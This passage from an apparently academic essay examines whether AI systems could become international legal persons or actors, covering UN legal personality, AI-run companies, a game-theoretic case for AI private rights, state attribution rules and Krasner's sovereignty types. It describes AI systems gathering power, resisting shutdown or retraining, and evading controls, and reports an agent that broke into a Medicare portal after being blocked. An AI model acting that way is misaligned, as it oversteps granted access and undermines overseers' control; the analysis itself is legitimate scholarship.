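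Goldstein also describes how AI systems might acquire such control. They could begin with strikes against the companies that use them, then pool money for research and adopt rules for collective decisions. Later they could pay for police forces to protect them from rogue humans and rogue AI systems, and eventually tax one another by force. By then they would be taxing, policing and defending a population, though one made up of AI systems, and would have a much better claim to be like units than an AI that only supported itself.

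## International legal personality beyond states and its possible extension to AI

The United Nations does not levy taxes and has no army of its own, so Waltz would not count it as a unit like a state. But it is an international legal person, so it can bring legal claims against states. Lawyers had to work out how something other than a state could have that status, and their answers are the closest thing to a precedent for AI.

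### What the court gave the United Nations

In September 1948, members of the Zionist armed group Lehi killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations (UN) mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly wanted to know whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to UN staff. The UN Charter did not address this, and Israel, the likely target of a claim, was not yet a member.

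The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) starts from the principle that the subjects of a legal system, meaning those who hold rights and duties in it, need not be alike, and that their nature depends on the needs of the community. In domestic law, for example, a baby and a bank are both legal persons but have very different rights.

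The International Court of Justice then noted that states had given the United Nations organs and tasks, promised to assist it, and granted it legal capacity and immunities on their territory. A 1946 convention also created rights and duties between the organization and each state that signed. The court found it hard to see how such a convention could work unless both parties were international persons, and concluded that the United Nations was one.

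The United Nations' right to bring claims followed from its work. It could hardly do its job if 58 foreign ministries had to act together every time someone injured it. It also sent people on dangerous missions, and they would be less independent if they had to rely on their own governments for protection. The court therefore held that the Charter gave the organization the power to claim on their behalf by "necessary implication". The judges were unanimous that the United Nations could claim for its own losses, but split 11 to 4 over claims for harm to the victims. Judge Hackworth, dissenting, thought the court was too ready to find powers that the Charter did not express.

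The organization could bring such claims even against non-member states. According to the court, fifty states representing the vast majority of the international community could create an entity with "objective international personality", which non-members also had to accept. Israel paid compensation in 1950.

The court also set limits, saying that the United Nations was certainly not a state, let alone a "super-state". Unlike a state, which has all the rights and duties international law recognizes, the United Nations has only those its purposes and functions require. To claim for harm to its staff, it must show that a state broke an obligation owed to the organization itself. It also cannot sue a state before the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to cases there.

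This reasoning does not require an international person to have a territory, a population or a human body. But the needs that mattered were those of a community of states, and the United Nations had its rights because states had given it work to do. No state has given the self-sustaining AI any work. The best argument for treating it as an international person might be that states need somebody to answer for the damage it causes, but that argument supports giving it duties, and only the rights those duties require.

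### The Red Cross, individuals and companies

The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private association under Swiss law, founded in 1863 by a group of Geneva citizens rather than by states. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 nevertheless give it the right to visit prisoners of war, and Switzerland recognized its international legal personality in a 1993 agreement. In 1999 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the committee could keep a former employee from testifying about what he had seen at work. States accepted these rights because the committee's work was useful to them in wartime. The Holy See and the Order of Malta, which are much older, have wider rights, including the right to exchange ambassadors.

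Individuals have international duties as well as rights. In 1946, the Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders of crimes under international law, reasoning that people commit such crimes and that the law can be enforced only by punishing them. Since 1998, anyone who claims that a state party has violated their rights under the European Convention on Human Rights has been able to bring a case directly to the European Court of Human Rights. But individuals cannot conclude treaties, and most of their international rights depend on treaties that states have joined.

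Companies acquired rights through contracts and then through treaties. In 1977 an arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, ruled against Libya for nationalizing the oil concessions of Texaco and another American company. He held that a contract governed by international law gave the companies a limited capacity to assert international rights against Libya. By contrast, the International Court of Justice had treated Iran's concession to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1952 as an ordinary contract, not a treaty. Today companies more often rely on investment treaties, in which two or more states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and let those investors take disputes to arbitration.

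### Five ideas of who is an international person

Lawyers can agree on these facts and still disagree about who counts as an international person. Roland Portmann's *Legal Personality in International Law* (2010) traces the disagreement to five conceptions of personality, each with different assumptions about where international law comes from.

In the **states-only conception**, which the German lawyer Heinrich Triepel helped to develop around 1900, international law arises from the common will of states and applies only to them. A treaty that mentions individuals gives rights only to the states that signed it, and those states owe it to one another to treat the individuals as agreed. An AI could never be an international person on this view, even if a treaty mentioned it by name.

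The **recognition conception** also begins with states but allows them to admit others, either explicitly or by treating them as rights holders. It fits much of the 1949 opinion, according to which the members endowed the United Nations with its capacities. Under this conception, states could grant an AI as much or as little personality as they liked, so they could give it to the supervised AI and refuse it to the far more powerful governing AI.

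Hersch Lauterpacht was a leading defender of the **individualistic conception**, the view that human beings are the ultimate subjects of international law because states consist of human beings. Basic human rights and the duty not to commit atrocities therefore apply to individuals whether or not their governments agree. On this view, an AI itself would have a claim only if its own interests mattered morally in the way human interests do. A company run by an AI might still deserve protection for the sake of its human shareholders, and people living under a governing AI would keep their rights against it.

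Under Hans Kelsen's **formal conception**, an international person is any entity to which international law gives a right, duty or capacity, with no prior assumption about which entities should qualify. No treaty in force clearly gives rights or duties to an AI system as such. If one did, the AI would, on Kelsen's view, be an international person to that extent, whether or not it was conscious or even had aims.

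The **actor conception** comes from Myres McDougal and Harold Lasswell at Yale. They saw international law as a continuing process of decision and asked who took part in it effectively. Rosalyn Higgins, who later became president of the International Court of Justice, likewise preferred the term "participants". Under this conception, a governing AI or a self-sustaining AI that governments had to bargain with would already be a participant. A rogue AI might be one until engineers cut it off.

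The actor conception is closest to the tests that international relations scholars use, but it poorly explains who holds legal rights. Many specialized agencies of the United Nations can conclude treaties, although they have far less influence than Al Qaeda had. What states agreed to or accepted better explains the rights of the United Nations, the Red Cross committee and foreign investors. An AI would therefore probably need the help of at least one state to gain international rights. It could get that help through a treaty among many states, an agreement with one state, or a company registered under one state's law.

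### Creation by treaty

Suppose a large group of states banned a type of weapon and wanted an AI system to monitor satellite images and factory records for violations. They could set up an organization to run the system and let it demand access to sites. If a state damaged the monitoring equipment, the 1949 opinion suggests that the organization could claim compensation without an express power to do so, provided its work required that power.

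If an AI acted for an international organization, the organization would normally be the international person, just as the United Nations is when its Secretary-General acts for it. States could instead write a treaty that gave the rights to the AI itself, but they would then have to decide who could retrain it or switch it off. If the members could do so by a vote, the AI would have legal standing but still be supervised. This would not make its legal personality a sham, because the members of the United Nations could also agree to dissolve the organization, and the International Court of Justice still found that it stood apart from them "in certain respects".

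A treaty generally cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted it. The court made an exception for an organization that fifty states had founded when the whole international community was not much larger. The United Nations now has 193 members, so a treaty among three allies would be a much weaker basis for demanding that China or Brazil deal with an AI as an international person.

### A special agreement with one state

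One government might also make a deal with a self-sustaining AI, such as promising to leave the AI's servers alone if the AI stayed out of the government's power grid. States already sign agreements with parties that are not states. The Geneva Conventions encourage governments and rebels to make special agreements on matters such as the treatment of prisoners, and provide that applying these rules does not change either side's legal status.

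It is doubtful whether a deal with an AI would bind a government under international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) governs treaties between states, but it leaves open the legal force of agreements with "other subjects of international law". The AI would therefore have to be a subject already or become one by signing. Under the recognition conception, signing could make the AI a subject if the government clearly meant to create international obligations.

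In 1999 the government of Sierra Leone and a rebel movement, the Revolutionary United Front, signed a peace agreement that included an amnesty. The United Nations and several states also signed it. In 2004 the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that the agreement was not a treaty and created no obligations under international law, although the rebels did have duties under the Geneva Conventions. A court could treat an AI's agreement with a government the same way, leaving the AI with duties toward the government but no international claim if the government broke its promise.

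The government could instead write its promise into domestic law, but a later parliament could repeal the statute. Such a law would do little to reassure an AI worried about how humans would behave after the balance of power changed.

### Companies that an AI runs

Incorporation is the easiest of the three routes because states already recognize one another's companies. In 2015 the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that existing US law might already make this possible for AI. A person could set up a limited liability company, adopt an operating agreement that required the company to follow the decisions of a software system, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers replied that a company with no members is generally dissolved under the statutes, and that courts would not interpret them as allowing software to run a company without owners.

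Argentine law is stricter at present. According to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, it does not allow a company without persons, either human beings or legal entities represented by humans. The bill that President Milei sent to the Senate in May 2026 would loosen this requirement as part of a general reform of company law. Its defenders included the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reported in June that he told senators there was no reason to expect "non-human" companies to be less safe.

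The bill was less radical than that name suggests, because it still required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*. In August, after weeks of criticism, the government announced that it would tighten the rules further. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the new text would require a natural or legal person to answer for an automated company. The company's governing body would also need at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. These changes would rule out a company with no human involvement.

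In September, experts told the news agency EFE that the plan was a leap into the void that could turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). The proposal was still a bill at the start of October, according to Abel's *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (2026).

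The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and parts of the natural environment. These laws prevent an AI from being a legal person but do not clearly stop a company from letting an AI make its decisions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would close that gap by barring AI systems from serving as directors or officers. None of these laws could prevent another country from creating an AI company, or a group of countries from giving an AI rights by treaty.

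Chesterman opposes legal personality for AI at present. He argues that something can be made a legal person for convenience, as companies are, or because it has moral worth, as human beings do. He sees no evidence yet that any AI has moral worth. He objects to the argument from convenience because legal personality for AI could let manufacturers avoid accountability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. Commerce doesn't require legal personality for AI either, because American law already enforces contracts that software makes for its users.

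He describes several options short of full personality. A state could reserve personality for humans and their institutions, or let AI systems act for others in areas such as trading and logistics but never in their own name. He also suggests an international charter to prevent one country from disrupting other countries' legal systems by recognizing or rejecting AI persons on its own. The charter would matter most if an AI could register a company in one permissive country and claim rights against many others.

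### An investment claim by an AI-run company

Suppose an AI makes all the business decisions of an Argentine company, which buys a data center in a country that has an investment treaty with Argentina. The host government then seizes the data center without paying compensation. There is no known ruling on such a claim, so the analysis here is an inference from cases about ordinary companies.

The company would first have to qualify as a foreign investor. In *Tokios Tokelés v. Ukraine* (2004), Ukrainians owned 99 percent of a Lithuanian company that brought a claim against Ukraine. The tribunal's president dissented, but the majority let the case go ahead because the treaty required only that the company be incorporated in Lithuania. Arbitrators who ignore the nationality of a company's owners would have little reason to care whether its manager was human. But some treaties also require real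 business activity in the home country, so a company with only a lawyer's address in Argentina might not qualify.

Tribunals usually expect an investment to involve a contribution of money or other assets, last for some time and carry risk. A data center easily meets this description, but servers rented by the month might not.

The investment must normally also be lawful. In *Inceysa v. El Salvador* (2006), a tribunal refused to hear a claim because the company had won its contract by fraud. A company could lose on the same ground if it hid the AI's role from regulators or entered a country without the human manager its law required. The self-sustaining AI would probably fail this requirement even if its front companies were properly registered.

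If the case went ahead, the host government could argue that it seized the machines to protect the public. Tribunals often accept this defense when a measure is proportionate and does not single out foreigners. If the company won, it could enforce the award against the government's commercial property in most countries.

An AI-run company could therefore probably bring such a claim and might win. The rights would belong to the company, and under the Argentine bill a human representative would have to sign for it. The AI would still benefit, because it would decide how the company spent the money. An AI could use international rights without being an international legal person itself, much as a human manager does.

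### The case for giving AI systems private rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems of the kind described in Goldstein's bargaining model should directly hold rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who injure them. They justify these rights on grounds of human safety, so their argument does not depend on whether an AI can suffer.

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals has an incentive to replace it with one that shares 80 percent, and the AI has reason to resist being shut down or retrained. Threatening it with punishment would do little to deter it, since it already expects one of these outcomes. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would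 be better off if neither attacked.

The following payoffs are illustrative. The first number in each cell is for the humans and the second is for the AI.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, the humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

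Contracts raise the payoff for peace. The two sides could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue for the breach. But they could make many small trades, such as humans providing computing power in return for medical research. If this trade is worth 0.5 a year to each side for ten years, the value of peace to each rises from 3 to 8, which is more than the 4 that an attacker would get.

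Trade does not remove the risk of war, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. If *T* is the total value of trade to each side and *p* is the chance that the other side keeps the peace, then keeping the peace is worth (3 + *T*)*p*. Attacking is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Peace is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/*T*. If trade is worth 5, each side does better by keeping the peace when it thinks the other is more than 20 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 1.25, the threshold is 80 percent.

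Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be shut down would do much less than contract rights. It benefits the AI only by making humans worse off, and humans cannot credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI becomes more capable. Critics can also doubt a promise to respect contract rights, because a legislature could cancel those too. The reply would have to be that humans would lose valuable trade by cancelling them, which is convincing only as long as the trade stays valuable.

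The main weakness of the proposal is that a powerful AI might gain more by taking the land and electricity humans use than by trading with them. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. But the principle compares trading with not trading, rather than with taking the other side's resources. Horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, but people stopped keeping most of them because their work was worth less than their feed.

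Private rights could also make war more attractive to the AI. An AI that is allowed to own property can save, buy chips and build up the means to attack. If what it could gain by attacking rose from 4 to 9 as a result, peace with trade worth 5 would bring it only 8, and it would no longer have a reason to keep the peace. Humans who saw this coming might attack early, which is the commitment problem in Goldstein's bargaining model. Salib and Goldstein accept that private rights are "not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways.

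They also respond to Chesterman's worry about AI persons that own nothing. Once an AI has property and expects to keep it, a court can threaten to take some of it away, so rights make legal duties enforceable. This works when courts can reach the AI's property, but the self-sustaining AI could keep most of its money and servers in countries that would not enforce the judgment.

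## The case that an AI is an instrument whose acts belong to companies and states

If an AI-run company wins an investment claim, the money legally belongs to the company, not the AI. Skeptics think everything an AI system does likewise belongs to someone else, because people choose its training and tasks, and a company or government deploys it. A foreign ministry that wonders whether an AI system has become an actor should therefore ask who deployed it.

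Skeptics argue that greater skill makes an AI system a better instrument, not an actor, and increases the responsibility of the people who use it. A cruise missile, for example, can correct its course better than any pilot could, but nobody considers it a party to the war.

### Three kinds of moral agent

In 2024 the international relations scholar Toni Erskine distinguished three kinds of moral agent. Most adults are "flesh-and-blood" agents. An organization is an "institutional" agent if it has an identity beyond that of its members, a procedure for making and reviewing decisions, a way to carry them out, continuity over time, and a conception of itself as a unit. Most states and multinational companies qualify, but failed states do not, and neither does the G7, which lacks the formal structure to make decisions as a body. "Synthetic" agents would be machines, and Erskine thought none existed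 yet.

Erskine argues that machines fail one requirement for moral agency, reflexive autonomy. A machine would meet it if it could evaluate and revise the code that guides it, and could choose to do otherwise for reasons of its own. Erskine doesn't require consciousness or emotions, since states lack them too, and people count as moral agents despite their limited knowledge, rationality and independence. The Phalanx, a naval defense system, can find, track and fire on a target without human intervention, but it cannot consider whether it ought to fire. Erskine calls this merely reactive autonomy, and holds that the plans such a machine carries out remain those of its engineers and operators.

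The requirement is too strict if it means that an agent must be able to rewrite its own workings, because no human can rewire their own brain. People reflect by reconsidering their aims, so a fairer test for an AI system would be whether it ever reconsiders the aims it was given, or only the means of achieving them.

Erskine also warns that people who mistake a machine for a moral agent may feel less responsible for what they do with it. South Korea's Super aEgis II, a robotic gun turret, can select and shoot targets by itself, but its makers require a human operator to enter a password and approve each shot. That safeguard does little if the operator approves whatever target the machine selects. The engineer Mary Cummings calls this kind of distance from one's own decisions a "moral buffer". Erskine expects governments that take a machine's advice about going to war to be tempted in the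 same way. She replies that responsibility does not shrink when people share it, especially with a machine, which cannot bear any.

The need to keep officials accountable is a good reason to be careful about calling a machine responsible, but it is not evidence about whether the machine has aims. If an AI system did have aims of its own, a government that denied this to keep its officials accountable would misjudge the system. The government could acknowledge the system's aims and still hold its officials accountable.

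### Agency as a status that others grant

Erskine treats agency as a capacity that a machine has or lacks. In *Agents without Agency*, a 2025 conference paper, Timaite and Castelle call it incoherent to treat agency as a property of an AI model. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status that people grant to others in particular situations. They cite a study in which people who had talked with a chatbot disagreed about whether it was an agent. That is weak evidence for their view, because people also disagree about matters of fact, such as whether a painting is a forgery.

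Timaite and Castelle's practical point is stronger. They adopt the idea of a "social license", by which a society decides which entities to treat as agents and hold accountable. Companies that sell AI agents have an incentive to persuade the public that their models act on their own, because some of the blame for any harm would then shift from the company to the model. They want regulators to decide whether to grant such a license.

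The two skeptical arguments are hard to combine. Erskine can say that an operator who treats a gun turret as responsible is mistaken, because the turret lacks the necessary capacity. Timaite and Castelle cannot appeal to such a fact, so they would have to object that granting the license has bad results. If most governments began to treat an AI system as answerable for its own conduct, Timaite and Castelle's theory would give them a reason to call it an agent, regardless of how it worked internally.

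### When a state must answer for an act

International law has long had rules for when a state is responsible for what someone else did. The International Law Commission collected them in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and four of them matter here.

A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, such as its ministries and its army, even when they exceed their orders. In 1914 two Mexican officers demanded money from a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and had him shot when he did not pay. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had used their official position to commit these acts.

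A state is also responsible for bodies that exercise public powers its law has delegated to them, such as a private company that runs a prison.

A state is responsible for the acts of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interpreted this rule strictly in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By the same standard, a government that paid for an AI system's development and supplied its chips would not necessarily have effective control of a particular operation the system carried out.

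Finally, a state answers for conduct that it later adopts as its own. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The court did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran, but it held that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and the authorities had decided to continue it.

The table applies these rules to the AI that negotiates over fishing rights and to the one that leaks a cloud company's diplomatic cables.

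| Ground for attribution | Supervised AI | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| State organ | Applies, because the ministry is an organ and uses the AI | Does not apply to the company, which is private |
| Delegated public power | Applies if the ministry has delegated the talks by law to a company that runs the AI | Applies only if the company was exercising public powers |
| Instructions, direction or control | Applies if a contractor runs the AI on the ministry's orders | May apply to the foreign state, if its intelligence service chooses the cables |
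| Later adoption | Applies if the government defends a contractor's use of the AI as its own act | Applies if the foreign government endorses the leak and continues it as its own operation |

Suppose the fishing AI broke into the other country's servers to learn the lowest offer that country would accept. The ministry would still be responsible even though nobody had told the AI to do this, just as Mexico was responsible for what its officers did. Lawyers could treat the break-in as the ministry's own use of a tool, so they would not have to call the AI an organ of the state.

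The control rule refers to persons, so the foreign state in the second case might argue that no person under its control had taken the cables. A court could answer that the state's intelligence officers were persons and had told the AI what to take. If the officers only accepted whatever the AI offered, the theft would be harder to attribute to their state.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI turns against the ministry that runs it. A state is not responsible for what its officials do as private individuals, but an AI has no private capacity, so perhaps everything it does on the ministry's computers is the ministry's act. However, a state is also not responsible for what rebels do with a tank they stole from its army. A rogue AI might be like those rebels, or like a missile that went off course, for which the state is responsible. Someone who denies that AI systems can be actors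 has to compare the AI to the missile, because the comparison with rebels already treats it as a separate party.

When a private company's AI acts for no state, its acts are not attributed to any state. The United States does not become responsible for a company's conduct merely because the company is based there. The government would be responsible only for its own failures, such as knowingly letting others use its territory to harm another country. The same applies to each of the dozen countries that host the self-sustaining AI.

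The governing AI is easier for lawyers, because it works through a president and a police force whose acts already count as the state's. Other governments would know which state owed them compensation. But to change that state's decisions, they would first have to find out who made them.

### How Australia and the European Commission have responded

Governments have so far dealt with AI systems much as the skeptics recommend. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending without the usual safeguards failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12,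 but the company did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

Australia held OpenAI to account for the breach of its health department website. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained by telephone to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges. In November the government announced plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies. It also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model they developed. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's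 Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, as saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", a comparison with a gun that treats the AI as an instrument.

Other ministers talked about the agent as if it were a person. ABC News reported Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying that it had "scaled the fence" around the data and that "it wasn't asked to". Timaite and Castelle fear that such language moves blame away from companies, but these ministers continued to blame OpenAI.

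The agent's independence may still have helped the company legally. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explained in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had the required intent or knowledge, which is very difficult when the agent does something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether this was because the company had broken no law.

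The details of the breach also support the skeptics. Dana McKay, an academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that calling the agent misaligned was "a bit disingenuous", because developers program these models to overcome obstacles. The agent switched methods when the first agency's site blocked it, but it kept working on its assigned task, and nothing in the published account suggests that it reconsidered it. The agent was more flexible than the Phalanx, but it fell short of Erskine's reflexive autonomy.

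The European Commission has also focused on companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the Commission's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the European Union's AI Act covers the incidents, and some argue that its research exemption prevents the Commission from acting. Both sides assume that any duties under the Act belong to the companies.

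These responses are good evidence about the present status of AI systems. The Medicare breach got Prime Minister Albanese's attention, which is part of Russett and Starr's test for an international actor. But he complained to Altman, because OpenAI could change how it ran its agents and could pay a penalty. Neither government has treated an AI agent as a party to deter or bargain with.

Rules that hold companies and states responsible for an AI system's acts are weaker evidence about what the system is than about who must answer for it. A zoo must pay when its tiger escapes and mauls someone, but this doesn't show that the tiger had no aims of its own. A government can also hold one party responsible for another's acts while treating both as actors. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States demanded that the Taliban hand over Al Qaeda's leaders, and then fought both groups.

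We also can't tell from these cases how governments would treat an AI with no operator, because each case involved a wealthy company that the government could locate. If the self-sustaining AI had broken into the Medicare portal, there would have been no chief executive Albanese could call to stop it.

### Gaps in responsibility, and actors that are not moral agents

The rules about companies can leave nobody liable. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* observes that no one can yet say who is liable when an agent breaches a company without human instruction. List predicted such responsibility gaps, and the difficulty of proving intent in the Medicare case is one example. Skeptics can reply that legislators could close the gap by making developers pay for any harm their systems cause, even if no one was careless. The offense that Australia is considering would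 partly close it.

This reply works as long as the developer still exists and has money. If thieves had copied the self-sustaining AI's weights, or its developer had gone bankrupt, there might be nobody worth suing. Even a solvent developer that paid every claim for its past mistakes could not switch the system off, and a government that wants to prevent the next attack needs to reach whatever is in control now.

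A skeptic could still compare the self-sustaining AI to a computer worm. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008 and was still infecting computers a decade later, but governments treated it as a technical problem and saw no point in negotiating with it. Being beyond anyone's control is therefore not enough to make software an actor. But Conficker could not accept an offer or change its plans in response to a threat. If the self-sustaining AI stayed out of a country's power grid in exchange for being left alone, and went back in when the government broke its promise, the comparison would no longer fit its behavior.

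Erskine's argument does not rule out such an AI being an actor, because it concerns who can bear duties and blame, and an actor in world politics need not be a moral agent. Governments exchange prisoners with terrorist groups without expecting them to respond to moral appeals. A loose alliance of militias may lack any procedure for reviewing its decisions, and so not be a moral agent, but a government can still arrange a ceasefire with it if its commanders respond to threats and offers.

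Even with this reply, an actor still needs aims. Erskine holds that an AI system's plans remain those of its engineers and operators until it can reflect on them and change them. If so, a system that cannot do this is not an actor either. Erskine's claim is convincing for the Phalanx and plausible for the Medicare agent, but not for the rogue AI, whose engineers are trying to stop what it is doing. List's comparison with parents and children suggests that the rogue AI's aims could be its own even if they came from its training.

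An actor that was not a moral agent would be harder to live with. Erskine points out that soldiers restrain themselves partly because they feel some sympathy for the enemy, want others to think well of them, or hope for mercy in return. A machine that could not suffer and did not care about its reputation would have none of these motives. A government could still threaten its servers or offer it electricity, but could not rely on the machine to spare civilians without a threat or an offer.

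## Whether sovereignty can be held in parts: Krasner's four meanings applied to AI

A threat or an offer works only if it reaches whoever makes the decisions. In the small country with the governing AI, that is the AI, which has most of the power, even though the president receives the ambassadors and has the right to rule. Whether either of them is sovereign depends on whether sovereignty can be divided.

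*Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?* (Philpott, 2001) describes two views on whether sovereignty can be held in parts, using terms from Michael Fowler and Julie Bunck. On the "chunk" theory, a state has either full sovereignty or none. On the "basket" theory, sovereignty is a collection of attributes, and different states have different ones. The best-known work to divide sovereignty in this way is Stephen Krasner's *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), which distinguishes four meanings of the word.

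### Four meanings of one word

International legal sovereignty is mutual recognition between legally independent territorial entities. Somalia had this kind of sovereignty in the 1990s but little of the other kinds. Its central government collapsed in 1991 and nobody controlled the whole country for years afterward, but Somalia remained a member of the United Nations.

Domestic sovereignty is the organization and effective control of authority within a polity. Taiwan has domestic sovereignty without general recognition. According to Krasner's *Recognition: organized hypocrisy once again* (2013), only about 20 states recognized its government in 2013, although it ran a rich economy and received US military aid.

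Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside actors from authority within a territory. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, gives Greece as an example of a recognized state that lacked it. Britain, France and Russia recognized Greece in 1832 but imposed a monarchy and chose the king, an underage Bavarian prince, Otto. Somalia, by contrast, could keep its Westphalian sovereignty during its collapse as long as no outsider tried to run it. The name is misleading, because the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 dictated how German princes had to treat religious minorities. Krasner later preferred "Vattelian", after Vattel, the Swiss jurist who developed the principle of non-intervention a century after the Peace.

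Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control movements across borders. East Germany had a great deal of it after building the Berlin Wall in 1961, although few states outside the Soviet bloc recognized the country and Moscow heavily influenced its politics. Interdependence sovereignty is hard to find without any domestic sovereignty, since controlling a border requires authority over the guards. By 2013 Krasner had merged the two, leaving three attributes, and wrote that every possible combination of the three existed somewhere in the world.

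### Why rulers break the rules

Krasner explains these mismatches with a distinction from James March and Johan Olsen. Rulers can do what someone in their position ought to do, which is a logic of appropriateness, or choose what they expect to bring the best results, which is a logic of consequences. Krasner argues that rulers usually follow the logic of consequences in international politics. They want to stay in power, so they listen to supporters at home, who may not care about another country's autonomy. The rules also conflict, because a government can't always respect both non-intervention and human rights. And no authority above states can decide which rule applies or stop a strong state from breaking it.

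Rulers sometimes give up their own autonomy for this reason. Greece lost a war with Turkey in 1897 and could not pay its debts, so it accepted a commission of the major powers that controlled its revenue from salt, matches, playing cards and the customs at Piraeus. In return it could borrow again. In other cases a stronger state leaves rulers no choice, as when a Soviet marshal served as Poland's defense minister.

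Krasner calls sovereignty "organized hypocrisy" because its rules last for centuries although rulers keep breaking them. If he is right, governments could insist that only humans may rule and still deal with an AI ruler whenever it suited them.

Philpott objects that Krasner collected violations without comparing them with the many times states respected one another's authority. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether violations are normal or whether the rules influence the states that obey them. Krasner answers that every major peace settlement from Westphalia in 1648 to Dayton in 1995 violated the model, but peace settlements are unusual moments. Krasner later estimated that a quarter to a third of recognized states lack effective domestic or Westphalian sovereignty. Even if that estimate is too high, a few clear cases are enough to show that a state can have some attributes of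 sovereignty without others.

### Whether the four meanings belong together

A more serious objection is that the four meanings differ in kind. Philpott's entry on sovereignty in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as supreme authority, and authority as a *right* to command. Interdependence sovereignty involves no such right. When smugglers get past a customs post, the state loses some control over its border but keeps its full right to search them. Philpott therefore denies that interdependence sovereignty is sovereignty at all, and warns that if the word could mean any assortment of privileges, it would no longer distinguish a state from other authorities.

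Philpott adds that an act counts as a violation of sovereignty only if there is a shared idea of what states are due. In 1921 China demanded that other powers respect its territorial integrity and give up special rights they claimed there. If China's sovereignty had been only the privileges it had at the time, it would have had no grounds for its demand.

Krasner replies that he is sorting the ways people use a word. He himself separates authority from control, treating Westphalian and international legal sovereignty as matters of authority, interdependence sovereignty as a matter of control, and domestic sovereignty as both. He also denies that sovereignty works like chess, where a player who moves a bishop straight instead of diagonally is no longer playing the game. A ruler who lets foreign bondholders manage the treasury still leads a sovereign state. Philpott instead compares sovereignty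 to informal basketball, where players foul constantly but the rules still define the game.

Philpott is right that control and authority are not degrees of the same thing. But this is a reason to keep Krasner's categories separate rather than abandon them, and Philpott himself calls the typology progress for the field. The distinction matters especially for AI because an AI might seize control by itself but can have authority only if others accept its right to command.

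### The four AI cases

The table shows what each AI system would hold itself, as distinct from what its operator or host state holds.

| Case | International legal | Westphalian | Domestic | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised AI | No | No | No | No |
| Rogue AI | No | No | No | No, though it evades controls on data |
| Self-sustaining AI | No | No, despite its independence | No, though it may control its own instances | No, though it evades controls on money and data |
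| Governing AI | No, the state keeps it | Unclear, and the state may have lost it | Control, but little authority | Some, through the police and central bank |

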